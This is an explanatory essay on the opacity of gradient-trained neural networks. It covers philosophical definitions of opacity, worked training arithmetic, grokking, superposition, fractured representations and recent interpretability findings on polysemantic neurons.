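# Why deep neural networks trained by gradient descent are opaque, and why this matters more for moral judgements than for image labels

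## What a trained network is and what it means to call it opaque

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. It takes in data, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a message, and outputs numbers that people read as a label, a score or a next word. A training procedure sets the adjustable numbers, rather than a person, by making many small corrections until the function's outputs fit a large collection of examples. Such networks sort photographs, screen medical scans and produce text. Companies also use them to decide whether a post is hateful, whether a request is harmful, or which of two answers is better.

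Anyone who has the file of a trained network can read every number in it, but the engineers who trained it usually cannot say why it gave one output and not another. Researchers call this opacity. To understand where it comes from, one has to know roughly what the numbers do.

### A function with adjustable numbers

Mathematicians write the network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) is the full list of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. The building block is the neuron. As Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define it, a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

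σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b)

A neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. A neuron with d inputs has d + 1 parameters. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer after the first takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. A "deep" network has many layers.

The function σ can be very simple. A common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. But σ must be nonlinear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. Without σ, two layers in a row would compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which multiplies out to (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), a single layer. A hundred layers would reduce to one in the same way. With a nonlinear σ, a large enough network can approximate a very wide range of relations between inputs and outputs.

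Training also requires the function to be differentiable in its parameters, which means that a tiny change in any weight should change the output by a tiny amount, at a rate that one can calculate. Early model neurons failed this requirement because their output jumped from 0 to 1 once the weighted sum passed a threshold. The slope of such a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, so it can't be used to work out which way to move a weight. The ReLU has a usable slope on its positive side, and the software assigns a value for the slope at its one kink.

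### How training sets the numbers

The loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from the output specified in the training example. As Rothschild (2026) describes it in *The New Associationism*, gradient descent starts from some initial setting of the parameters, works out which small adjustments would most reduce the loss, makes them, and repeats. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and η is a small number that scales the step.

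A simple case is a network with one parameter, f(x) = wx, and one training example, with input 2 and target output 6. With w = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so increasing w slightly reduces the error. A step with η = 0.05 moves w to 1.8, the output to 3.6 and the error to 5.76. Training a real network applies the same arithmetic to all its parameters at once, usually on a small random batch of examples at a time. The backpropagation algorithm makes this practical by calculating all the slopes together.

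Training requires right answers. In the textbook case, people supply them by labelling thousands of images "cat" or "non-cat". Such labels are expensive, and much current practice begins with self-supervised learning, in which the data supply their own targets. A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the token that actually came next serves as the answer. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the loss from about 1.6 to about 0.7. With images, one can cover some patches of a picture and train the network to fill them in. Rothschild counts next-token training as ordinary supervised learning whose labels come from the text itself. He finds it surprising that such a simple target yields systems that translate,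 summarise and hold a conversation.

To turn a network trained in this way into a classifier, engineers typically replace its last layer, which in a language model scores the possible next tokens, with a new layer that has one output for each label. They then train it further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Sometimes they adjust only the new layer, but often they adjust every parameter a little. The labels may be "cat" and "non-cat", or they may be "acceptable" and "unacceptable", attached to short descriptions of what somebody did. In both cases the procedure compares an output with a label and adjusts the weights, and no step depends on whether the label records what is in a photograph or what an annotator thought of someone's behaviour.

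### Secrecy, skill and complexity

People who complain that such a system is opaque can mean different things. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three meanings. A company or a state may keep its system secret. The system may be open, but the reader may never have learned to read code or mathematics. Or the reader may have full access and training and still not understand the system, because the calculation does not come in a form that people can reason with.

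A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, and some developers publish their weights. An untrained reader can study or hire an expert. Neither disclosure nor expertise helps with Burrell's last case, which she traced to a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, quotes that passage and likewise sets aside concealment and lack of expertise to ask about the opacity that troubles the skilled people who build and use these systems. This is the sense that matters for a trained network, because publishing a language model's weights ends the secrecy about them but leaves everyone about as puzzled by its answers as the company that trained it.

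### Three attempts at a definition

Philosophers of science described this problem before deep learning became common. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) discusses simulations whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. It defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person could not know all of these elements, given their nature.

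Humphreys deliberately leaves "relevant" open, since what counts as relevant varies with the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a certain step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. If every multiplication in a large neural network is relevant, the network is permanently opaque, because no human being could ever know them all. But if a modest number of patterns in the calculation determine the result, somebody might one day find them, and the opacity would reflect only the present state of knowledge. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and one would still have to work out where in the tape to look for turbulence or temperature. Someone with a complete record of a network's activations would likewise still have to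 find the relevant patterns in it.

Creel objects to the emphasis on speed. Even a trivial calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, yet a person can check it afterwards from the code and the logs. She argues that the obstacle to checking is the size of a computation and the way its steps interact. A person might not live long enough to check every step of a long program, or might check them all and still not know how they together produce the result.

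In place of a single notion she proposes three kinds of transparency, any of which a system can have without the others:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it, because their programmers have added patches over the years that work for no principled reason.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the written code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists found that they had less of it than they supposed when they compared two standard software packages and turned up coding errors nobody had known about.
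- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and no study of the program text would reveal it.

Creel applies the scheme to neural networks. Someone who has the weights and the input can trace how thousands of neurons respond to a new image, layer by layer, until they reach the classification. They still won't know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed, so the network lacks functional transparency. Creel also cautions that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that is learned. Engineers know the first very well (for gradient descent it fits on one line), but they cannot state the second.

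In 2024, Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist who also writes philosophy, distinguished two kinds of what Creel calls functional opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the output it does for a given input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its training data led to its parameters. A doctor asked to explain a cancer diagnosis could give either kind of explanation, by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms turned out to have cancer.

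The phrase "in general" means that a network is still opaque if experts can sometimes account for a single output but cannot do so as a rule. One of the two conditions can also hold without the other, as a thought experiment of Søgaard's shows. Training starts from random numbers, and by an extremely unlikely coincidence those numbers might equal the final weights of a network that has already been trained. The two networks would then be equally hard to read, although one of them had not been trained on any data.

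### A tree and a table

A small example shows what the missing explanation would look like. Søgaard uses a decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules, that sorts coloured objects. If the object is red, the tree answers 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box. If it is blue, the answers are reversed. Anyone can read these rules, apply them, and say why a particular object received a 1.

A network with three hidden neurons can do the same job. Its two inputs are "red" (1 for red, 0 for blue) and "cylinder" (1 for a cylinder, 0 for a box). The hidden neurons use ReLU activations, and an output above zero counts as 1. The weights are invented, but they are about as untidy as those training tends to produce.

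| Neuron | Weight on "red" | Weight on "cylinder" | Bias | Weight into the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | −1.1 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| B | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −2.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

The output has its own bias, 0.6, making thirteen parameters in all. For a red cylinder the activations are 0.3, 0 and 0.9, and the output is −0.36 + 0 + 0.63 + 0.6 = 0.87, so the answer is 1. A blue box gives 0.48, a red box −0.80 and a blue cylinder −0.66. The answers match the tree's in all four cases.

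The table fully describes this network, but the rule is not written anywhere in it. A person can work the rule out with a pencil in perhaps ten minutes. Neuron B is active only for blue cylinders and A mainly for red boxes, and both push the output down. Deleting neuron C changes none of the four answers, which would be hard to guess from its row of numbers. Because the rule can be worked out so quickly, the network is not inference-opaque by Søgaard's definition. He argues that size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque.

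The largest networks already had hundreds of billions of parameters when *Variational quantum algorithms for machine learning* (2023) appeared. At one parameter a second, reading a hundred billion of them would take more than three thousand years. The reader also couldn't count on finding neurons as easy to interpret as B, because a single neuron in a large network often responds to several things with no evident connection.

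In the tree, the rule that produces the answer also explains it, so somebody who disputes the result can point to the line that is wrong. A large network has no such line. Humphreys, in an earlier book that Creel discusses, concluded that where opacity cannot be removed, science should stop insisting on transparency, treat its models as black boxes and improve them by trial and error. Creel thinks this gives up too soon, since people need some view of the process both to explain a result and to notice when it is an artefact of the machinery. Trial and error also requires someone who can recognise an error. A person can check the label "cat" by looking at the photograph, but it is much less clear where to look to check a judgement that an action is wrong. So the practical question about an opaque network is what can replace the missing explanation, and for which uses the replacement is good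 enough.

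## How gradient descent produces a function that nobody designed

Engineers choose a network's architecture (how many neurons it has and how they connect), its training data and its loss function. Gradient descent then sets the weights. If the network is small enough, a person can work through this procedure by hand.

### One update by hand

The function f(x) = w₂·ReLU(w₁x) is a network with one hidden neuron and two weights. The only training example has input 1 and target 1. Both weights start at 0.5, the loss is ½(f − 1)², and the step size is 0.4.

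The output is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is 0.75 too low. The chain rule of calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight:

- For w₂ it is the error times the hidden neuron's activation, −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375.
- For w₁ it is the error times w₂ times the input, −0.75 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.375.

Both slopes are negative, so both weights go up by 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15. They are now 0.65, and the output has risen from 0.25 to 0.4225. Two more steps bring it to 0.84.

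The slope for w₁ contains w₂, and the slope for w₂ depends on w₁ through the activation. How far one weight moves therefore depends on the other's current value. In a large network, each correction depends on many other weights, whose values come from the random start and all the earlier corrections. No step in the procedure assigns a role to any weight. If a group of weights ends up detecting whiskers, many small corrections happened to produce that result, and nobody recorded it.

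### Different weights, the same function

The weights 1.3 and 0.325 also multiply to 0.4225. A network with these weights gives the same output for every input as the one with 0.65 and 0.65, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c. Multiplying the first weight by c and dividing the second by c leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many pairs give the same function. The loss depends only on the output, so it is equal for all these pairs and cannot determine which one training ends with.

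Reordering the hidden neurons gives more sets of weights that compute the same function. The three hidden neurons that sorted the cylinders and boxes could be placed in any of six orders, as long as each keeps its own weights. A layer of n hidden neurons has n! possible orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons, and each hidden layer of a deep network can be reordered separately. A neuron's position in its layer has no meaning, which is one reason an engineer learns very little by comparing two trained networks number by number.

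Networks that compute the same function can still respond differently to further training. If the two weights are 0.65 and 0.65, the next step on the same example takes the output to 0.64, but if they are 1.3 and 0.325, it takes the output to 0.86, because the larger first weight makes the slope for the second one steeper. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) uses the physicists' term "gauge symmetry" for changes of internal description that leave chosen outputs unchanged, and points out that two representations may match on everything observed but differ once somebody intervenes.

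### Concepts that nobody listed

People who train a classifier on labelled photographs choose its output categories, such as "cat". Self-supervised learning lacks even these human-chosen categories, since neither the data nor the loss includes a list of the concepts that a good predictor would need. If representing sarcasm or guilt helps to predict the next word, training may well build some representation of it, but without a name and in no particular place.

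In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) recount earlier work on a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained only to predict moves in Othello. The training data consisted of sequences of legal moves, and nobody told the network that there was a board, yet researchers found the state of the board encoded in its activations. A later investigation found that the network kept track of the board using a great many local rules. For example, after a move to A4, with B4 and C4 occupied, one rule marked B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. A human player would state a single rule for all such lines.

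The investigators knew what to look for because Othello is played on a board. But nobody has a complete list of what a model trained on general text might have learned to represent.

### Søgaard's five suspects

The opacity described so far seems to have several sources. Søgaard, who separated inference-opacity from training-opacity, tried to find out which properties of networks cause each kind. He starts with a model that everybody finds transparent, adds one property, and checks whether the model has become opaque. If it has, the property is sufficient for opacity. His transparent models are small decision trees and small Naive Bayes classifiers. A Naive Bayes classifier weighs each piece of evidence separately, using a probability estimated from counts in the data.

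| Property | Søgaard's test case | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A tree with millions of nested rules | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | A small Naive Bayes classifier, which already uses probabilities | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | A small decision tree, which is already nonlinear | No | No |
| Undefined variables | A tree with a compound variable, such as mass as volume times density | No | No |
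| Incremental training | A network with two weights that learns from batches in random order | No | Yes |

Size alone does not make a classifier training-opaque. A Naive Bayes classifier might call a short film review positive because four good words outweigh two bad ones. The argument that size causes opacity is that longer reviews contain too many such words to hold in short-term memory, so nobody can say why the classifier reached its verdict. But however large the classifier is, each of its parameters is still a frequency that anyone can recompute from the data.

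Incremental training makes a network opaque because the result depends on the order of the examples. If we add a second example to the two-weight network, with input 2 and target 1, we can take one step on each example, starting again from weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The network's output for input 1 ends at 0.53 if the old example comes first and at 0.71 if the new one does. Engineers usually shuffle the data at random and keep no record of the order, and without that record even two weights can't be explained. Søgaard allows one exception, for algorithms that reach the same result regardless of the order of the examples.

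He argues convincingly that size makes networks opaque, but less convincingly that other properties do not. When someone objects that a long chain of ReLUs or a complicated mixture of variables is hard to follow, he replies that length and complexity are themselves forms of size. If he can always give that reply, it is difficult to see how his test could find any other property responsible. Classifying each property as either a cause or not also hides a difference of degree. In a Naive Bayes classifier with a billion parameters, one can look up a single word and see whether it counted for or against a classification. One cannot learn this from a single weight in a network of the same size, because the network's variables have no defined meaning.

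In practice, a network's size also contributes to training-opacity. Anyone who knows the order of the two examples can redo the arithmetic above, so a log of the training makes that small network transparent. A full log would help much less with a large network. Søgaard puts the number of interactions to summarise at m × n² or more, where n is the number of parameters and m the number of batches.

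Søgaard considers the objection that the properties make models opaque in combination. He answers that he has found no small model that is inference-opaque, and hypothesizes that none exists. Two of the experiments described below are relevant to that hypothesis.

### Equal scores, different functions

The interchangeable weight pairs compute the same function, but training can also produce different functions with the same test scores. Suppose a network computes g(x) = ReLU(x) + a·ReLU(−x), and all the training data have positive x. The second term is then zero for every example, and so is the slope of the loss with respect to a, so training never changes a. For the input −1, the trained network outputs whatever value a was randomly given at the start, such as 0.3 or −0.8. Networks with these two values of a get the same score on a test that uses only positive numbers.

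D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that practical systems have this problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. They trained models that differed only in details such as the random seed, which determines the initial weights, and then ran stress tests on inputs unlike the training data. Models with nearly equal scores on the ordinary test performed differently on the stress tests. One model may rely on a shortcut that another does not, and an engineer cannot use the ordinary score to choose between them.

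The study is six years old, and today's models learn from far more data, which determines more of the function. But the reasoning applies to models of any size. Something else determines whatever the data do not, and that may be the random starting weights.

### An algorithm recovered from the weights

In one well-known case, researchers did find out what a trained network was doing. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like addition on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes these transformers as having a single layer.

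The networks had learned to add by rotation. On the twelve-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 corresponds to an angle of 270 degrees and 5 to 150. The sum is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which points to 2. The network never handles angles directly. It represents each number by sines and cosines and combines them by a school identity:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For 9 and 5 this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees. The matching identity for the sine gives 0.87, which rules out 300 degrees, the other angle with that cosine.

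*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the transformers used waves of three to eight different frequencies. With only one wave, the right answer would score barely higher than its neighbour, because neighbouring positions on a clock with 113 positions are only about 3 degrees apart, and the cosine of 3 degrees is almost 1. Using several frequencies helps because a wrong answer that scores nearly as high as the right one on one wave usually scores much lower on another.

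Nobody had put trigonometry into the training. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by analysing the weights and activations and by removing components to see how the output changed, a method called ablation. They also explained part of how the algorithm arose. Networks trained on such tasks show grokking, which means that they fit the training examples quickly but only much later begin to solve new ones. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a transformer trained on modular division. It fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on new problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands more, and it mastered them at about 79,000. Inside the addition networks, Nanda and colleagues found three continuous phases behind what looks from outside like a sudden insight. The network memorised the examples, gradually built the trigonometric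 mechanism alongside, and finally shed the memorised part.

This is about as complete an explanation of a trained network as anyone has produced, and it fits Søgaard's guess that small models can be understood. But it stretches his definition, because the experts needed a research project to find the algorithm rather than seeing it "upon inspection". Clock addition also has a tidy mathematical solution that they could recognise. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis is harder for other modular operations, since some have no such analytical solution.

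The task and the loss also don't determine a single mechanism. The 2025 paper on modular addition reviews work in which changing the architecture or training settings led to different circuits for the same sums, although it argues that these circuits share an abstract algorithm. The trigonometric solution still recurs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network that learned to add from pictures of numbers used the same trigonometric identities. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) works with modulus 113 and trains on 30% of the sums. It proposes removing the architectural freedom that lets a network memorise, in the expectation that the network will then learn the trigonometric solution directly. That would mean designing a little more of the function in advance, which engineers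 can do when they already know what the solution looks like.

Language models seem to add less elegantly. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which one of Anthropic's Claude models computed 36 + 59 partly by using a rough rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92.

### The same picture, different insides

The strongest evidence that training can leave a network's insides disordered comes from Kumar and colleagues' own experiments. They used networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, and running it over all positions produces the image. Since the inputs are just positions, one can also draw each hidden neuron's activations as an image, and so see everything the network does on one page.

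Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor picked favourites from fifteen images, and the site mutated the networks behind them to make the next fifteen. Over many generations, with no set target, users arrived at a skull, a butterfly and an apple, among thousands of other images. Kumar and colleagues converted the networks behind these three images into ordinary layered form without changing what they compute. They then trained the same architecture from random weights, using 100,000 steps of gradient descent, to reproduce each picture at 256 × 256 pixels.

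The copies look the same as the originals but differ greatly inside. In the Picbreeder skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the two halves match only at the output, after twelve layers of irregular patterns. Changing one weight at a time also shows the difference. In the original skull, one weight opens the mouth and another produces something like a wink, whereas changes in the copy mostly smear the picture. In the Picbreeder apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side.

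Kumar and colleagues call the disorder a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means things that should vary independently affect each other. The orderly opposite is a unified factored representation. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed target tends to produce fractured entangled representations, including in large models. They suspect that such representations also underlie superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons.

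The researchers checked some obvious ways in which the contrast might be an illusion. Plain ReLU networks came out just as disordered, so the unusual mixture of activation functions in Picbreeder networks was not responsible. They also tested whether the copy had order that was spread over combinations of neurons. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in the activations, made the copy look only slightly tidier. Changes along random directions in the weights still distorted the copy, while the original kept its symmetry.

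This evidence has weaknesses. Three pictures are a small sample, and they came from the successes of a site where people chose images they liked. Researchers also judge how orderly the networks are largely by eye. The two processes differ in several ways at once, since Picbreeder networks start small and grow, and they had symmetry long before the skull appeared. Kumar and colleagues do not blame gradient descent itself. They cite a 2011 study in which Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm, given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced more bloated networks than the users had. This suggests the fixed target matters more than the method of reaching it.

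The skull also complicates Søgaard's hypothesis. The original network and its copy have the same architecture and produce the same picture, and both are small enough to display neuron by neuron. Yet an observer can describe how the original builds the skull and can hardly begin to describe how the copy does. If the copy counts as small, it is close to the small opaque model that Søgaard had not found.

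### What followed in 2026

How a network computes a function internally can matter even when its outputs are correct. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by training networks further after they already computed the right function. Their simplest case is |x|, which can be built by hand as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so that a single later weight can change the slope on both sides. They compared hand-built networks with networks that had learned |x| by gradient descent. They trained both on positive x only, taking the slope from 1 down to 0.25 and back twenty times, and then measured the error for negative x. The error grew much faster in the networks that had learned the function by gradient descent.

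The orderly networks had this advantage only when the slope changed in small increments, and they did no better when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which doesn't share the symmetry. The Picbreeder images gave similar results over thirty rounds, although the trained competitors were the best from a search over many settings. The orderly networks forgot more when the researchers added spare neurons to them. Engineers commonly make classifiers by fine-tuning an existing network, so a difference that no test of the original network can detect may show up in the classifier.

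Sheppard and colleagues asked whether gradient descent could be steered towards order. They trained a second, small network to compress the activations of the first, and added its reconstruction error to the first network's loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

Regular activations are easier to compress, so the extra term rewards regularity, and λ sets how strongly. On the butterfly, successful runs produced networks with more symmetrical internals. Other runs failed, depending on the random seed, and the networks shown as examples drew the insect's small body slightly less well. On division modulo 97, the median run with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, needed 98,000 steps to solve new problems. The best version of the method reduced the median to 8,000.

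This work is all small-scale, and Lehman and Stanley co-wrote both follow-ups and the 2025 paper, so none of it is an independent check. Still, it weakens the idea that gradient descent must produce disorder. Sheppard and colleagues attribute the disorder to the usual loss, which depends only on how well the network fits the data and not on how it achieves that fit. They also warn that a representation people find hard to read isn't necessarily disordered, since a network might represent something well in a form unfamiliar to us.

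Researchers don't yet know whether large language models are fractured inside. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered 9 each time. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, which could mean that its arithmetic had become unified or only that more training data had covered the gap. Sheppard and colleagues note that researchers have found orderly structures for counting, colours and days of the week in language models, but also that GPT-5's score at following instructions fell by 18.3% when testers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in an orderly way and thinly covered ones in fragments. Nobody has yet measured this in a large model, and errors in behaviour are weak evidence about the inside, since a network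 can be fractured and still give every answer correctly, as the network that copies the skull does.

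## Why single neurons are hard to name

If every neuron in a network responded to one recognisable thing, someone could label each neuron and then read the network like a wiring diagram. Labelling neurons worked for the three-neuron network that sorted cylinders and boxes, where neuron B was active only for blue cylinders. It has worked much less well in networks of useful size, and researchers disagree about why.

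The neuron researchers argue over most is 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Researchers usually work out what such a neuron does by running many pictures through the network and looking at the ones that activate it most. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this neuron "responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in the Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things with no evident connection, and monosemantic if it responds to one.

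Polysemantic neurons make a network's calculations harder to trace. When neuron 4e:55 raises the activation of a neuron in the next layer, its own activation may be the same for a cat as for a car, so a reader cannot tell from that activation alone which was in the picture.

The word "polysemantic" describes only what researchers observe. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes this observation from superposition, which is one hypothesis about its cause.

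### Five features in two dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. With two neurons, the activations are a point on a plane and each feature is an arrow on it. Only two arrows can be at right angles to each other, but many more fit at narrower angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a small network to test whether training would produce such an arrangement.

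They invented the data, so they knew exactly what the features were. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network must squeeze the n numbers into a smaller number m and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the arrow for one feature. If the arrows have length 1, the entry of WᵀW for a pair of features is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. This is how much of one feature leaks into the output for the other, and it is zero when the arrows are at right angles. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

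With five features and two hidden numbers, the result depends on how sparse the features are. If they are usually present, training keeps the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. If they are rare, training can keep all five, spaced 72° apart around a circle. Suppose the features are a cat, a violin, a car, snow and bread, in that order around the circle, and the bias b is zero for now. The table gives the outputs. Where the ReLU has replaced a negative number with zero, the original number is in parentheses.

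| Feature | Direction | Output when only the cat is present | Output when the cat and the car are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Violin | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Car | 144° | 0 (−0.81) | 0.19 |
| Snow | 216° | 0 (−0.81) | 0 (−0.50) |
| Bread | 288° | 0.31 | 0 (−0.50) |

When only a cat is present, it adds 0.31, the cosine of 72°, to the output for each of its neighbours. A bias of −0.31 brings both neighbours down to zero but also lowers the cat's own output to 0.69. Making every arrow about 20% longer and changing the bias to −0.45 can restore the cat's output to 1 while keeping its neighbours at zero. The output for a faint cat is still too low, since an input of 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

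The arrangement fails when the cat and the car appear together. Their arrows are 144° apart and nearly cancel, so the output for each is only 0.19. The violin's arrow lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, so its output is 0.62 even though no violin is present. The bias makes this case worse. With the longer arrows, the outputs for the cat and the car both drop to zero, leaving only the violin, at 0.45.

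Such failures matter little if they almost never happen. If each feature is present in one input out of a hundred, independently of the others, only 2% of the inputs with any of the five features have more than one. If each is present in half of all inputs, the figure is 84%.

### Where the arrangement switches

An even smaller case shows how sparsity determines whether features share a neuron. Suppose a network has one hidden number for two equally important features, each present with probability p. It can use the number for one feature, recover that feature perfectly, and always output the average for the other, with an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can use positive values for one feature and negative values for the other. It then makes mistakes only when both appear, with an expected error of p²/3.

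When both features are always present, devoting the number to one of them gives a smaller error than sharing it between them (0.08 against 0.33). When each is present a tenth of the time, sharing gives the smaller error (0.003 against 0.031). If p is the probability that each feature is present, the two errors are equal at p = 4/7, and below that the better solution switches abruptly to sharing. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when p is below 0.16.

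Elhage and colleagues call these abrupt switches phase changes, by analogy with melting and freezing. In their runs with twenty features and five hidden numbers, the less important features began to share first, often as pairs of opposite arrows. A network without the ReLU kept the five most important features and discarded the rest, however rare the features were.

The pentagon also shows why a single unit could be hard to name. The first of the two hidden numbers goes up strongly for the cat and slightly for the violin and the bread, and goes down for the car and the snow. These hidden numbers are not neurons in Elhage and colleagues' sense, because the hidden layer has no activation function and the whole pentagon can be rotated without changing any output. In a layer with an activation function, the individual axes are special, and features sometimes line up with them. If the five features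 are equally common, equally important and independent, they can go round the circle in any of twelve orders with the same loss. In that case, you learn nothing about either of two features from the fact that they share a unit.

The experiment shows that training can produce superposition. It is weaker evidence about InceptionV1 or a language model, because nobody has a list of the true features to check against. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Much of the field nevertheless accepted superposition as the main reason for polysemantic neurons. Researchers paid less attention to individual neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to separate features that share neurons.

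### The V shape

Cammarata, who helped describe the cat and car neuron, now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. On 15 October 2026 he published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, on the website of Goodfire, the interpretability company where he works. He argues that most neurons in modern networks have a meaning people can recognise, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples.

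He looked again at the pictures that activate 4e:55 and suggested that what they have in common is a V shape, as in the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) lists the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train.

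People had already considered that a neuron might respond to a feature shared by cats and cars. The Effective Altruism Forum post *what are polysemantic neurons* explains how to test this. If the neuron responded to sleekness, for example, it should also fire for snakes and ferrets. The post reports that researchers had run such experiments and found that these neurons fire only for cats and cars. If Cammarata's examples are right, that was false of 4e:55. The method was sound, but it could only test ideas that somebody had already thought of, and apparently nobody had tried pool tables.

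Cammarata also withdraws the example that first introduced superposition in InceptionV1. In 2019, he and Olah found a neuron for cars whose output seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which a later layer would recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

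He proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would find "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, because the connection is visible only in the record of its training.

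The original researchers could interpret almost nothing in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools. He retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He says the small ones had broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things, and the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

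### What the percentages count

The figures that drew most attention concern language models.

| Audit | Model | Unit and criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that counted as interpretable on the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

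The middle row comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), which reports 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata started the 2023 project while at OpenAI. In Qwen3-32B, a newer open model from Alibaba, he estimates that a further 7% of poles have two related jobs and that his team does not yet understand 2–4%.

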